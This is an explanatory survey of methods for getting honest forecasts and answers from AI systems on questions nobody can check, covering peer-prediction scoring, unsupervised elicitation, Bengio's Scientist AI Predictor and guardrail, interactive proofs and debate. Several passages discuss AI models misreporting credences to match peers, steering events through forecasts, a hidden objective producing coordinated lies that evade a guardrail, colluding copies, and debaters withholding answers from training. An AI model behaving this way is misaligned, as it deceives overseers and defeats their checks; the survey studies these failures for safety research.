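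### Predicting other forecasters

If a question has no known answer, a designer can score reports against a substitute. In reciprocal scoring, the substitute is other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruited people with good forecasting records, divided them into separate groups and rewarded each person for predicting the median forecast of another group.

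In their first study, they randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary Brier scoring or a control group with no reward for accuracy. The questions were resolvable, so they could check how accurate the forecasts were. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, adds that forecasters under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under Brier scoring. It also notes that the study's design was closer to a related method, which scores people against an estimate built from other people's forecasts.

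In the second study, top forecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Their answers converged on a ranking that Karger and colleagues consider sound in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under each policy. The study shows that the method is practical but provides little evidence that it is accurate.

Like other forms of peer prediction, reciprocal scoring can lead to a poor equilibrium. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research. In each case, none of them gains by being the only one to switch. But if one of them is known to always do the research, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number,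 the others can win only by doing the research too.

The method also discourages forecasters from using information that others lack. If a model's credence is 20% but it expects the other group's median to be 60%, it does best by reporting 60%. To counter this, Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a given article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

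This remedy doesn't work well for language models with similar training, because what one misses the others may miss too. It is also least useful when a model knows something that no other forecaster knows, which is what makes latent knowledge valuable. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about human extinction, but acknowledge that its benefits may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

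### Markets that settle themselves

A forecaster has less reason to hide private information if the person she is scored against will also learn it. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) use this idea in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* to run a prediction market without verifying the outcome.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability.
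2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else is paid for how much she improved on the forecast before hers, with the final forecast standing in for the truth.

A forecaster who moves the market's forecast from s to q receives f ln(q/s) + (1 − f) ln((1 − q)/(1 − s)), where f is the final forecast. Suppose she moves it from 50% to 70%. If the market closes at 90%, she earns 0.9 ln 1.4 + 0.1 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.25. If it closes at 20%, she loses about 0.34.

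If a forecaster reports honestly and later forecasters believe her, she expects the final forecast, on average, to equal her own credence. She might still be tempted to exaggerate, because a more certain final forecast can pay her more. Srinivasan and colleagues show that her influence on the final forecast shrinks exponentially with the number of independent forecasters after her. Suppose each later forecaster has evidence that points to "yes" with probability 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.3 if it is no. By the paper's bound, 32 later forecasts are enough to keep the expected final forecast within one percentage point of her credence, whatever she reports. With enough later forecasters, honesty is strictly better for her than any other strategy if the others are honest.

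If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so nobody is paid. Everyone swapping "yes" and "no" can still be an equilibrium.

The proof makes five assumptions:

- All the forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, and they all know this.
- They share a prior.
- Different evidence always leads to different credences.
- Given the true answer, one forecaster's evidence reveals nothing about another's.
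- Everyone's evidence is at least somewhat informative, and nobody's is close to conclusive.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to defend for language models, because different models may make the same mistakes. The market's predictions would then converge on a shared mistake with growing confidence. Srinivasan and colleagues list empirical tests as the most important next step.

### Correcting for a noisy evaluator

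*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) introduced surrogate scores, which use an unreliable verdict and correct for its errors. Suppose the engineer's quick inspection passes 20% of unsound designs and fails 10% of sound ones. If a model's credence that a design is sound is p, its credence that the design will pass should be 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p). If she applied the Brier score directly to the inspection result, a model with a credence of 97% that the design is sound would get its best expected score by reporting about 88%.

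Let B₁ be the Brier penalty that a report would get if the design were sound, and B₀ the penalty if it were unsound. The corrected penalty is

- (0.8 B₁ − 0.1 B₀)/0.7 if the design passes, and
- (0.9 B₀ − 0.2 B₁)/0.7 if it fails.

For a report of 90%, B₁ is 0.01 and B₀ is 0.81, so the corrected penalty is −0.104 for a pass and 1.039 for a fail. If the design is sound, the average penalty is 0.9 × (−0.104) + 0.1 × 1.039 = 0.01, the same as the ordinary Brier penalty. If it is unsound, the average is 0.81, which also matches the ordinary penalty. The model therefore has the same incentive to be honest as it would if she knew the truth.

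The method requires a verdict with known error rates, and *Replication Markets* (2020) identifies finding one as the remaining challenge. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes ways to build a verdict from other forecasters' predictions, for instance by averaging them and moving the average further from 50%. The resulting score is only as reliable as the assumptions about those forecasters.

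The errors must also be unpredictable. If the inspection misses every case of hidden corrosion and almost nothing else, it could still pass 20% of unsound designs overall. A model that recognises corrosion would then expect the inspection to pass the design, and would score best by calling it sound. This is the learnable mistake that Friedl and colleagues describe, and a correction based on average error rates doesn't remove it.

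Consistency checks rely only on logic, so they need fewer assumptions, but they also put looser limits on what a model can report. A bridge that lasts 120 years must last its first year. If a model honestly reports a 99.98% chance that the bridge will last its first year, which the engineer can eventually score, consistency requires only that its forecast for 120 years be no higher, so it could report 99% or 40% and still pass.

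### Training a model on its own labels

The theory does not determine which disposition a model learns in training, so we need experiments to measure how far truthfulness carries over to other kinds of questions. Damani and colleagues' model, for example, was much better calibrated on the kind of question it was trained on than on other datasets.

Some researchers try to avoid all outside labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a base model label examples as true or false using a method called internal coherence maximization.

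1. The method starts by giving a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the other labels.
3. It fixes contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem that are both labelled true.
4. It keeps the change if the labels as a whole now predict one another better or contradict one another less. Early on it sometimes keeps a worse set, so that it doesn't get stuck.

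The researchers then trained the model on the finished labels. It judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92.0% after training on correct labels. When judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% after training on labels from human annotators.

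They also tested guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which models outperform people. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model was right about 80% of the time, both with its own labels and with correct ones.

Wen and colleagues also tested the method at a larger scale. They used it to label 5,000 comparisons between replies and trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with the resulting rewards. A stronger reward model rated this version about as highly on average as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, but rated it higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming.

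The method finds labels that express a single concept the model already has, which may not be the concept the researchers want. When they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers the explanation that choosing the jointly most probable labels amounts to choosing the simplest set, where the base model determines what counts as simple. This works if the base model's expectations are close to the process that produces the true labels, so simplicity can favour the truth only on subjects where the model's earlier training has already made the truth the simplest pattern.

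In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods nearly matched these results. For two of the tasks, training the model on its own first guesses after removing contradictions was almost enough. They also had trouble reproducing the original method. On the comparisons of helpful replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a developer without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop.

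They suspect that some of the success on TruthfulQA came from leaked information. The consistency rule there used the correct labels to determine which answers to a question must share a label. If one answer was obviously false, the model could infer the labels of the others. On the mathematics and helpfulness tasks, much larger training sets raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the labels were correct. The simple methods mostly gained nothing from the extra data, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy.

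### Harder tests

Those datasets were favourable in other ways too. Truth was the most prominent pattern in them, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lacked each of these features. They tested methods that use no labels, along with a probe trained on an easy, labelled task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger.

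To make a feature other than truth prominent, they added text saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the verb tense changed it by less than 2.

They also used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, almost every method's predictions, including those of the probe trained on number comparisons, matched political leaning better than accuracy. A method that picks up what a character believes, or which side a statement favours, fails in much the same way as an evaluation simulator, although nobody had rewarded these models for pleasing an evaluator.

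Results with unbalanced data were mixed. On one task, telling malicious computer commands from safe ones, no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75 when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. The number-comparison probe, which didn't use those examples, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. So what a probe learns from trivial statements can carry over to a very different task, at least in the larger model.

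To test methods on questions without a correct answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions. A good method would give confident scores to the solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions. Every method they tested gave the opinions scores nearly as confident as those for the solutions. Combining several probes, or mixing the two kinds of training, helped in some tests but not reliably.

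These experiments used Llama models from 2024, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. The experiments didn't include methods that retrain the whole model. Newer models might do better. But the label-free methods are meant for tasks where nobody has the answers, so a failure there could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

Commenting on Shrivastava and colleagues' post, one reader worried that developers would respond to each new test with the smallest fix that passed it. A reply proposed a higher standard, under which a method would have to solve about 90% of the problem across many realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, without exploiting differences between the tests and real use.

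## Training a predictor that is never rewarded for an answer's effects

Most ways of training a model on questions that nobody can check need a substitute for the answer, such as other forecasts or a fallible inspection. Bengio and colleagues instead propose training a network to explain a fixed collection of data, and then asking it about the explanations. Their design, the Scientist AI Predictor, is the most developed attempt so far to argue that training on an honest objective produces a safe system. The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

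Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues sets out what such a design would require but doesn't give a complete algorithm.

### One claim from brochure to probability

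An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so it may learn to repeat people's claims and imitate their motives. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would rewrite the text before training. Software would mark direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts. It would record almost everything else as a communication act, a statement that a particular source said a particular thing. For example, a page from the Flat Earth Society would become a true record of what the society said.

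Suppose a manufacturer's brochure says a coating stops steel from rusting, but a bridge inspector writes that coated steel rusted. The probabilities below are invented.

1. The software records both documents as communication acts, with their authors and dates.
2. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden variables, which are statements that might explain the records. One of them must be the claim itself, "the coating stops rust". Another might be that the manufacturer exaggerates.
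3. The Predictor gives each hidden variable a probability, and training favours probabilities that explain the records well. Say the claim starts at 50%. The manufacturer would print it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.9 if it were false. The inspector would report rust with probability 0.1 if the coating worked and 0.8 if it didn't. The claim's probability is then 0.0475/(0.0475 + 0.36), or about 12%.
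4. An engineer asks whether the coating stops rust, phrasing the question as a fact, and the best answer is 12%. If she asks whether the manufacturer's next brochure will repeat the claim, the best answer is about 91%.
5. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the same Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

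A hundred websites that copied the brochure would barely change the 12%, because they would probably have copied it whether or not it was true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, gives an example of a withheld answer. A user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm.

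The training objective must have a single minimum at the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities implied by the data and a broad prior that favours simple explanations. The posterior includes probabilities for questions that nobody will ever resolve, so such an objective would extend the incentive guarantee to those questions. But exact posteriors are usually impossible to compute, and the accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power.

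### Training that ignores what answers bring about

Counterfactual oracles hide the answers that are scored, which removes the reward for steering events. Bengio and colleagues would instead fix the whole dataset before the Predictor answers anyone. They call the training consequence-invariant, because nothing in the objective, the weight updates or the choice between saved versions may depend on an answer's effects. This rules out keeping whichever version made the more accurate published forecasts, because doing so can select for steering. It also rules out keeping the version that a company's customers liked best.

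The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, because a question can include the assumption that the system announces a particular number. If several numbers would each prove accurate if announced, Bengio and colleagues have separate software outside the network choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig's set-valued answers would remove this choice.

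They also define consequence-invariance mathematically, as a symmetry between futures that the prior treats alike. In their example, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for "right" is self-fulfilling. A predictor could therefore steer the counter towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, so if it forecasts 75% at −5, it must forecast 25% at +5. It therefore cannot steer towards +10 from both positions.

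The predictor could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on which symmetries the prior contains. Bengio and colleagues require symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will make asymmetric errors. They acknowledge that this symmetry is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Training will stop short of the perfect posterior, and a low average loss can hide a few serious lies. The safety argument is therefore about imperfect predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set threshold compared with giving no answers. The harm might be that people lose the ability to shut the system down. They argue that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor,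 for three reasons:

1. Serious harm takes many coordinated errors. If the guardrail watches a mental-health chatbot, for example, it would have to pass many harmful replies over a long period.
2. Predictors with such errors are rare at every level of loss. Among predictors with about the same loss, which form a loss band, most make errors that don't add up to a harmful plan.
3. Training has no signal that favours the dangerous ones, because it never takes account of an answer's effects.

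Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band under random initialisation, before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within any band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Within each band, training raises the dangerous fraction to at most C × R. The overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, so it can't exceed C × R either.

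These numbers are purely illustrative:

| Largest dangerous fraction before training (R) | Enrichment by training (C) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 million | 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁹⁴ |
| 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 1, so no protection |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | Above 1, so no protection |

The first fraction comes from an example by Bengio and colleagues, in which a chatbot harms 100 users and gives each of them 100 safety-critical replies, so the guardrail has to make 10,000 errors. If 1 predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000.

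The case for a tiny R is much weaker if the errors aren't independent. Suppose a predictor has learned one false rule, such as "replies that users enjoy are harmless". That rule could produce all 10,000 errors, and the dangerous fraction might then be close to 1 in 100. Neural networks are useful because they apply what they learn to many similar cases, so we should expect them to repeat their mistakes too. Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

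They also argue geometrically that a random pattern of errors is unlikely to line up with a given harm, because a predictor answers a vast number of possible queries and the harm depends on relatively few of them. They acknowledge that this argument can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where many predictors have nearly the same loss. A general rule that affects the loss only slightly might be one example.

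### Measuring the two numbers

Bengio and colleagues say that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. R is especially hard to estimate for good predictors because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts well, so ordinary sampling wouldn't find any networks in the loss bands that training eventually reaches.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could achieve only by incredible luck. But a network with low loss can do many things that a random one can't, including modelling how people deceive each other. The argument holds only if dangerous predictors are rare among networks with low loss, and the fact that random networks are incapable doesn't show that.

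The paper proposes tests that could disprove the assumptions. Researchers could train many networks, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. They could also check whether features that training responds to, such as the size of the weight updates, predict which networks are dangerous. If these features do, C may be large. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence, because the search might have missed the dangerous networks.

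Even a perfect posterior might not be safe behind this guardrail, because it checks one answer at a time and small risks can accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers added 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, and the effects added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the posterior's whole series of answers stays within the risk limit.

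### Facts in subjects where nobody observes them

The Predictor's training data would contain statements marked as facts mostly in mathematics, programming and science, and almost only claims about human intentions or politics. In the interview, Bengio said that the verified facts are essential because the network learns from them how to express a property of the world, and people can later use the same form to ask about other subjects. The content of these facts hardly matters, and computer programs are their most important source.

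The hidden variables are supposed to extend this meaning to subjects without observed facts. Bengio and colleagues argue that one fact about the world can explain many claims by different people in different languages, which is simpler than explaining each claim separately. They describe this as an assumption to test, for example by asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, or by translating the claim.

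The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could imagine the method either working well in psychology or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that if it failed, the Predictor would likely be uncertain and give answers far from 0 and 1. That would be fairly safe. A worse possibility is that the Predictor comes to treat "X is true" as meaning "well-informed people would say X", since that reading could also explain a great many claims. It would then confidently simulate how people would evaluate a claim.

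Canavan and colleagues' number-comparison probe tracked political leaning better than accuracy, which gives this worry some support. But they probed an existing language model, so the result may not carry over to a network trained from scratch on separated facts and claims.

### A hidden aim as a source of coordinated errors

A learned objective would be an efficient way to produce coordinated errors. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry out plans that depend on past answers. But the same weights answer every query, so a network with a hidden objective could give compatible false answers without any communication between queries, much as copies of a model can collude.

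Training might favour such a network even if it never rewards an output's effects. One participant in the forum discussion *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the best predictor of the data will probably be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because such systems are unusually general. Another replies that developers make predictors by fitting models to past observations, not by trapping an existing agent and asking it to predict. This explains why a predictor need not have an aim, but it doesn't rule out an aim that forms because it helps the model fit the data.

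Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden optimiser would have to either reveal its reasoning in the Explainer's statements, where auditors could find it, or keep its explanations harmless-looking and sustain a pattern of errors about harm. They say the objective penalises such a pattern, and they expect it to be rare. They require training to give real weight to questions about harm. But nobody can compute the exact posterior, so a practical objective would have to penalise these errors indirectly, through their conflict with the data and with the network's other answers. A consistent set of false answers about events that haven't happened yet might receive only a small penalty.

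They admit that the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Their honesty standard compares an answer with the posterior, but the network might contain beliefs that it can't express in the statements people use to question it. In a safety conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the system may withhold knowledge but maintains that it won't lie. The authors think the safety bound doesn't require a full solution, because a hidden belief is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors. That is correct within the theorem, but it means that safety again depends on R and C.

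### Outside criticism and the first experiments

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the earlier 2025 design, objects that an honest answer can still be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail is meant to catch such answers, but it can do so only if the designers have specified the relevant harm. The post also argues that enough intelligence easily leads to the goals and affordances that the design tries to limit.

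Another of the post's objections is that a system can't learn cause and effect from passive data unless it makes causal assumptions or takes actions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes usually come before effects. The 2026 design includes that assumption, and Bengio says the Predictor could also learn from records of other agents' actions and their results. The post's last worry is that training on human text would bring back potentially malicious characters. Recording text as communication acts addresses this worry more directly than the others.

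*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is similarly cautious, with a safety case that does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. Wiblin (2026) reports a more practical criticism, that frontier systems are improving so fast that the approach may arrive too late to matter.

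In the interview, recorded in April 2026, Bengio described two planned experiments. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would train an existing model further with the new objective and see whether deception falls as the training continues. In early work, almost any further training had lowered the benchmark scores of most open-weight models, which complicated measurement. Their developers had probably trained them too closely to the tests.

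According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. The mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch, so a guardrail made by retraining an existing model wouldn't have it. Bengio expects that early versions won't fully meet the theorem's conditions but thinks they would probably still be safer than current monitors.

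## Incentive guarantees compared with verification guarantees

An incentive guarantee covers only systems that maximise their expected score, while a verification guarantee holds whatever a system aims at. However, a verification guarantee needs an exact definition of what counts as correct. Computer scientists have developed both kinds of guarantee for counting the solutions of a logical formula, so we can compare them directly.

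Suppose an engineer describes the possible states of a bridge with 20 yes/no variables, such as whether a certain bolt is loose or a certain lane is full. She writes a formula that is true in the states where the bridge fails, and asks an AI system how many of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states make it true. A computer could check the answer by trying every state, but with 200 variables there would be too many states to try, and she would need some other reason to trust the count.

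### Paying for the count

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, get the count by paying for it.

1. The system reports a count, y.
2. The engineer picks one state at random, by tossing a coin for each variable, and tests whether the formula is true in it.
3. She treats y/2²⁰ as a forecast that the formula would be true, and pays by the Brier rule.

If the correct count is K, the formula is true in a random state with probability K/2²⁰. By the standard Brier proof, a system that knows K gets its best expected score only by reporting K. The engineer evaluates her formula once, and the system does no work beyond counting. Azar and Micali prove that one message is enough for every counting problem of this type, a class that conventional one-message proofs almost certainly can't handle.

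The weakness is that the incentive can be tiny. A count that is wrong by one shifts the forecast by 1/2²⁰, and the expected loss is the square of that, about 9 × 10⁻¹³. (The version of the Brier rule in the 2012 paper doubles this loss.) For the loss to reach one cent, the engineer would have to offer a payment of up to about $11 billion. An error of one can still matter a great deal, because a count of 0 means that the bridge never fails and a count of 1 means that it can. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* treats the gap in expected payment between the best and second-best message as a separate property of a protocol.

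Azar and Micali point out that the prover can be any process whose output maximises the expected reward, whether or not it wants money. Training at best approximates such a process. A trained system with a regret of 0.001 could be wrong by about 33,000 states.

The rule can also favor a report that the system is certain is wrong. If the system gives 50% probability to a count of 0 and 50% to a count of 1,000, its best report is 500.

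### Proving the count

In an interactive proof, a verifier questions an untrusted prover. The standard interactive proof for counting is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992. Goenka and Jhanwar (2026) explain it clearly in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*.

The engineer first turns her formula into a polynomial g that equals 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false. For example, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The count is then the sum of g over every combination of 0s and 1s. She and the system do all their arithmetic modulo a large prime p, keeping only remainders after division by p.

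1. The system claims that the sum is K.
2. It sends a polynomial in one variable, which is supposed to be the sum of g over all settings of the other variables, with the first variable left open.
3. The engineer checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to K. She then picks a random number below p, and the system has to justify the polynomial's value at that number.
4. They repeat this for each remaining variable, fixing one more variable at a random number each time.
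5. Once every variable has a number, the engineer calculates g at that point herself and compares it with the system's last claim.

The formula "a or b" has three solutions. Suppose the system claims there are four, and let p be 101. The correct first polynomial is T + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3 rather than 4, so the system has to send something else, say 2T + 1. The engineer draws 5, which commits the system to a value of 11, when the correct value is 6. In the second round, the correct polynomial is 5 − 4T, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6 rather than 11, so the system sends 5 + T. The engineer draws 3, which commits the system to the claim that g is 8 when a = 5 and b = 3. She calculates g herself, gets 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, and rejects the count because −7 and 8 are not equal modulo 101.

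The lie would have gone undetected only if she had drawn a number at which the false polynomial and the correct one agree. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance was at most 1 in 101 per round. For a formula with m clauses, each joining up to three variables with "or", the total chance of accepting a false count is at most 3m/p. With 100 clauses and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, that is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. A more capable prover can't improve these odds, because it must send each polynomial before seeing the next random number.

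| | Rational proof | Interactive proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the system sends | One number | The count, then 20 polynomials |
| What the engineer does | Tests one random state | Checks each polynomial, then evaluates g once |
| If the count is wrong by one | Expected loss of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ | Rejection, except with probability 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Systems covered | Those that know the count and maximise their expected payment | All |

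The prover does most of the work in an interactive proof. The engineer's work grows in proportion to the size of the formula, but a standard prover's work roughly doubles with each extra variable. Goenka and Jhanwar reduce the prover's work for formulas with few clauses per variable by adapting faster counting algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, without changing the engineer's side of the protocol.

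Programmers have also begun to build such proofs into working tools. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) presents a solver that proves its own results for a more general counting problem. It was competitive with leading solvers that don't prove theirs. The verifier's running time was negligible, and its chance of accepting a false result was at most 10⁻¹⁰. *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive proofs to a model checker, a program that tests whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state.

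### Checking the scoring code

Anyone who relies on an incentive guarantee can at least verify that the scoring formula is strictly proper. The proof is a short piece of algebra, and software such as the proof assistant Lean could check it.

The code needs a separate check because computers round numbers. A program that stores scores in the common 32-bit format can round each one by about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is tens of thousands of times more than the loss from miscounting by one. Rounding could therefore make a wrong count the best report even though the formula is strictly proper. The check also has to cover every step between the score and the update to the model's weights. In GRPO, for instance, the standard division by the spread of scores removes a proper rule's incentive even when the code applies the rule correctly.

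Even a perfect result here would only establish that the objective rewards honesty, not that the trained model is honest.

### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student whose language model answers "42" to an algebra question. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can't tell from that average whether 42 is right. The paper proposes training a model to give an answer and then prove it correct to a simple, hand-written verifier through an interactive proof.

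The verifier's protection against false answers, called soundness, holds for every question and every prover. The model's ability to convince the verifier is measured only on average, over the questions it is likely to face. A badly trained model will fail to prove many of its answers, but it will rarely get a false one accepted. If a model convinces the verifier 96% of the time, and the verifier accepts any given false answer with probability at most 1%, then at least 95% of the model's answers are correct. The student can also discard the answers that the verifier rejects.

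One of the two training methods proposed by Amit and colleagues rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now widespread, as an implementation of this method. Azar and Micali had earlier used the same payment rule in theory to show that multi-round rational proofs can handle everything that interactive proofs can. The reward gives the model a reason to produce proofs, and the verifier still rejects false ones if training goes wrong. That protection requires a sound verifier, and an ordinary set of software tests isn't sound, because a faulty program can pass it.

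The verifier in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) is a trained network. The method could therefore extend to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but its soundness then also depends on training.

The verifier can also be a person. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study someone who checks a model's claim with small random tests. For example, she can check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides by a random list of 0s and 1s. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time, so it passes five tests at most 1 time in 32. But if she carries out each test correctly only 98% of the time, she may accept a correct product only about 90% of the time after five tests. Adding more tests catches more false claims but also wrongly rejects more true ones.

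The verification bound on accepting a false claim holds whatever strategy the model uses, provided we know how often each test passes a false claim. Nobody knows this rate when the verifier is a model checking answers to difficult science questions. When Zhang and colleagues simulated this setup, the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

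### Debate as a proof system

The sum-check protocol works because the engineer can evaluate her polynomial at strange inputs such as a = 5. A lawyer who judges whether the clauses of a contract are fair can't answer such a question. So for tasks that depend on human judgement, researchers want proofs that treat the judge as a black box that answers only ordinary questions.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, meets this requirement by adding a second prover. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a long calculation. The other names one step that it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation has 1,048,576 simple logical steps,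 the judge reads 20 bits to find the step and 3 more for its result and its two inputs.

An honest debater can win this game whatever the opponent does. But if both debaters prefer the same false answer, Bob raises no objection and the judge accepts the answer. Only the judge's last check is verification, and the earlier steps rely on the debaters' incentives.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful, and replaces the second debater with spot checks. Its main method needs the calculation to be robust, meaning that the result would stay the same if a small share of the human judgements in it changed. If a verdict on a contract combines 10,000 judgements and would survive changes to any 1% of them, the number to check is roughly 100, multiplied by a factor that depends on the protocol and the confidence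 required. There is no such shortcut if the verdict depends on every judgement.

A dishonest debater can also win by breaking an easy question into many claims that are too hard for anyone to check. Even an honest opponent who knows the argument contains a flaw can't find it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making debaters write out the full argument in a form that people can check, but doing so is often impractical.

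*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead has Bob assign a probability to each of Alice's claims. Alice must then identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If her argument has a flaw that neither of them can locate, Bob's low probabilities stand and Alice loses. She can also lose with a correct argument if its conclusion is highly sensitive to the exact probabilities of its parts.

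This protocol's guarantee applies at equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing strategy. It is therefore an incentive guarantee, and it fails if training doesn't get close to an equilibrium. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one way this could happen, in which a debater withholds its best answers so that training never reinforces them. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and the July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

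### Tests, proofs and calibration audits

Researchers can sometimes verify part of a trained model instead of its answers. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes small trained components that answer yes/no questions about people by following chains of statements. For all 23 training runs that had learned the task, the researchers proved that the component answers correctly for inputs of any length, provided the questions meet some conditions. Lean checked nine of the proofs.

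In one of the failed runs, the component was right on all 3,000 random test inputs when researchers let it run until it settled. But the model reads the component's output before then, when it is still wrong for chains of four or more statements. The proof check rejected the component, although the tests had missed this error. The proofs take the component's input as given, so they don't cover mistakes the model makes in reading the text.

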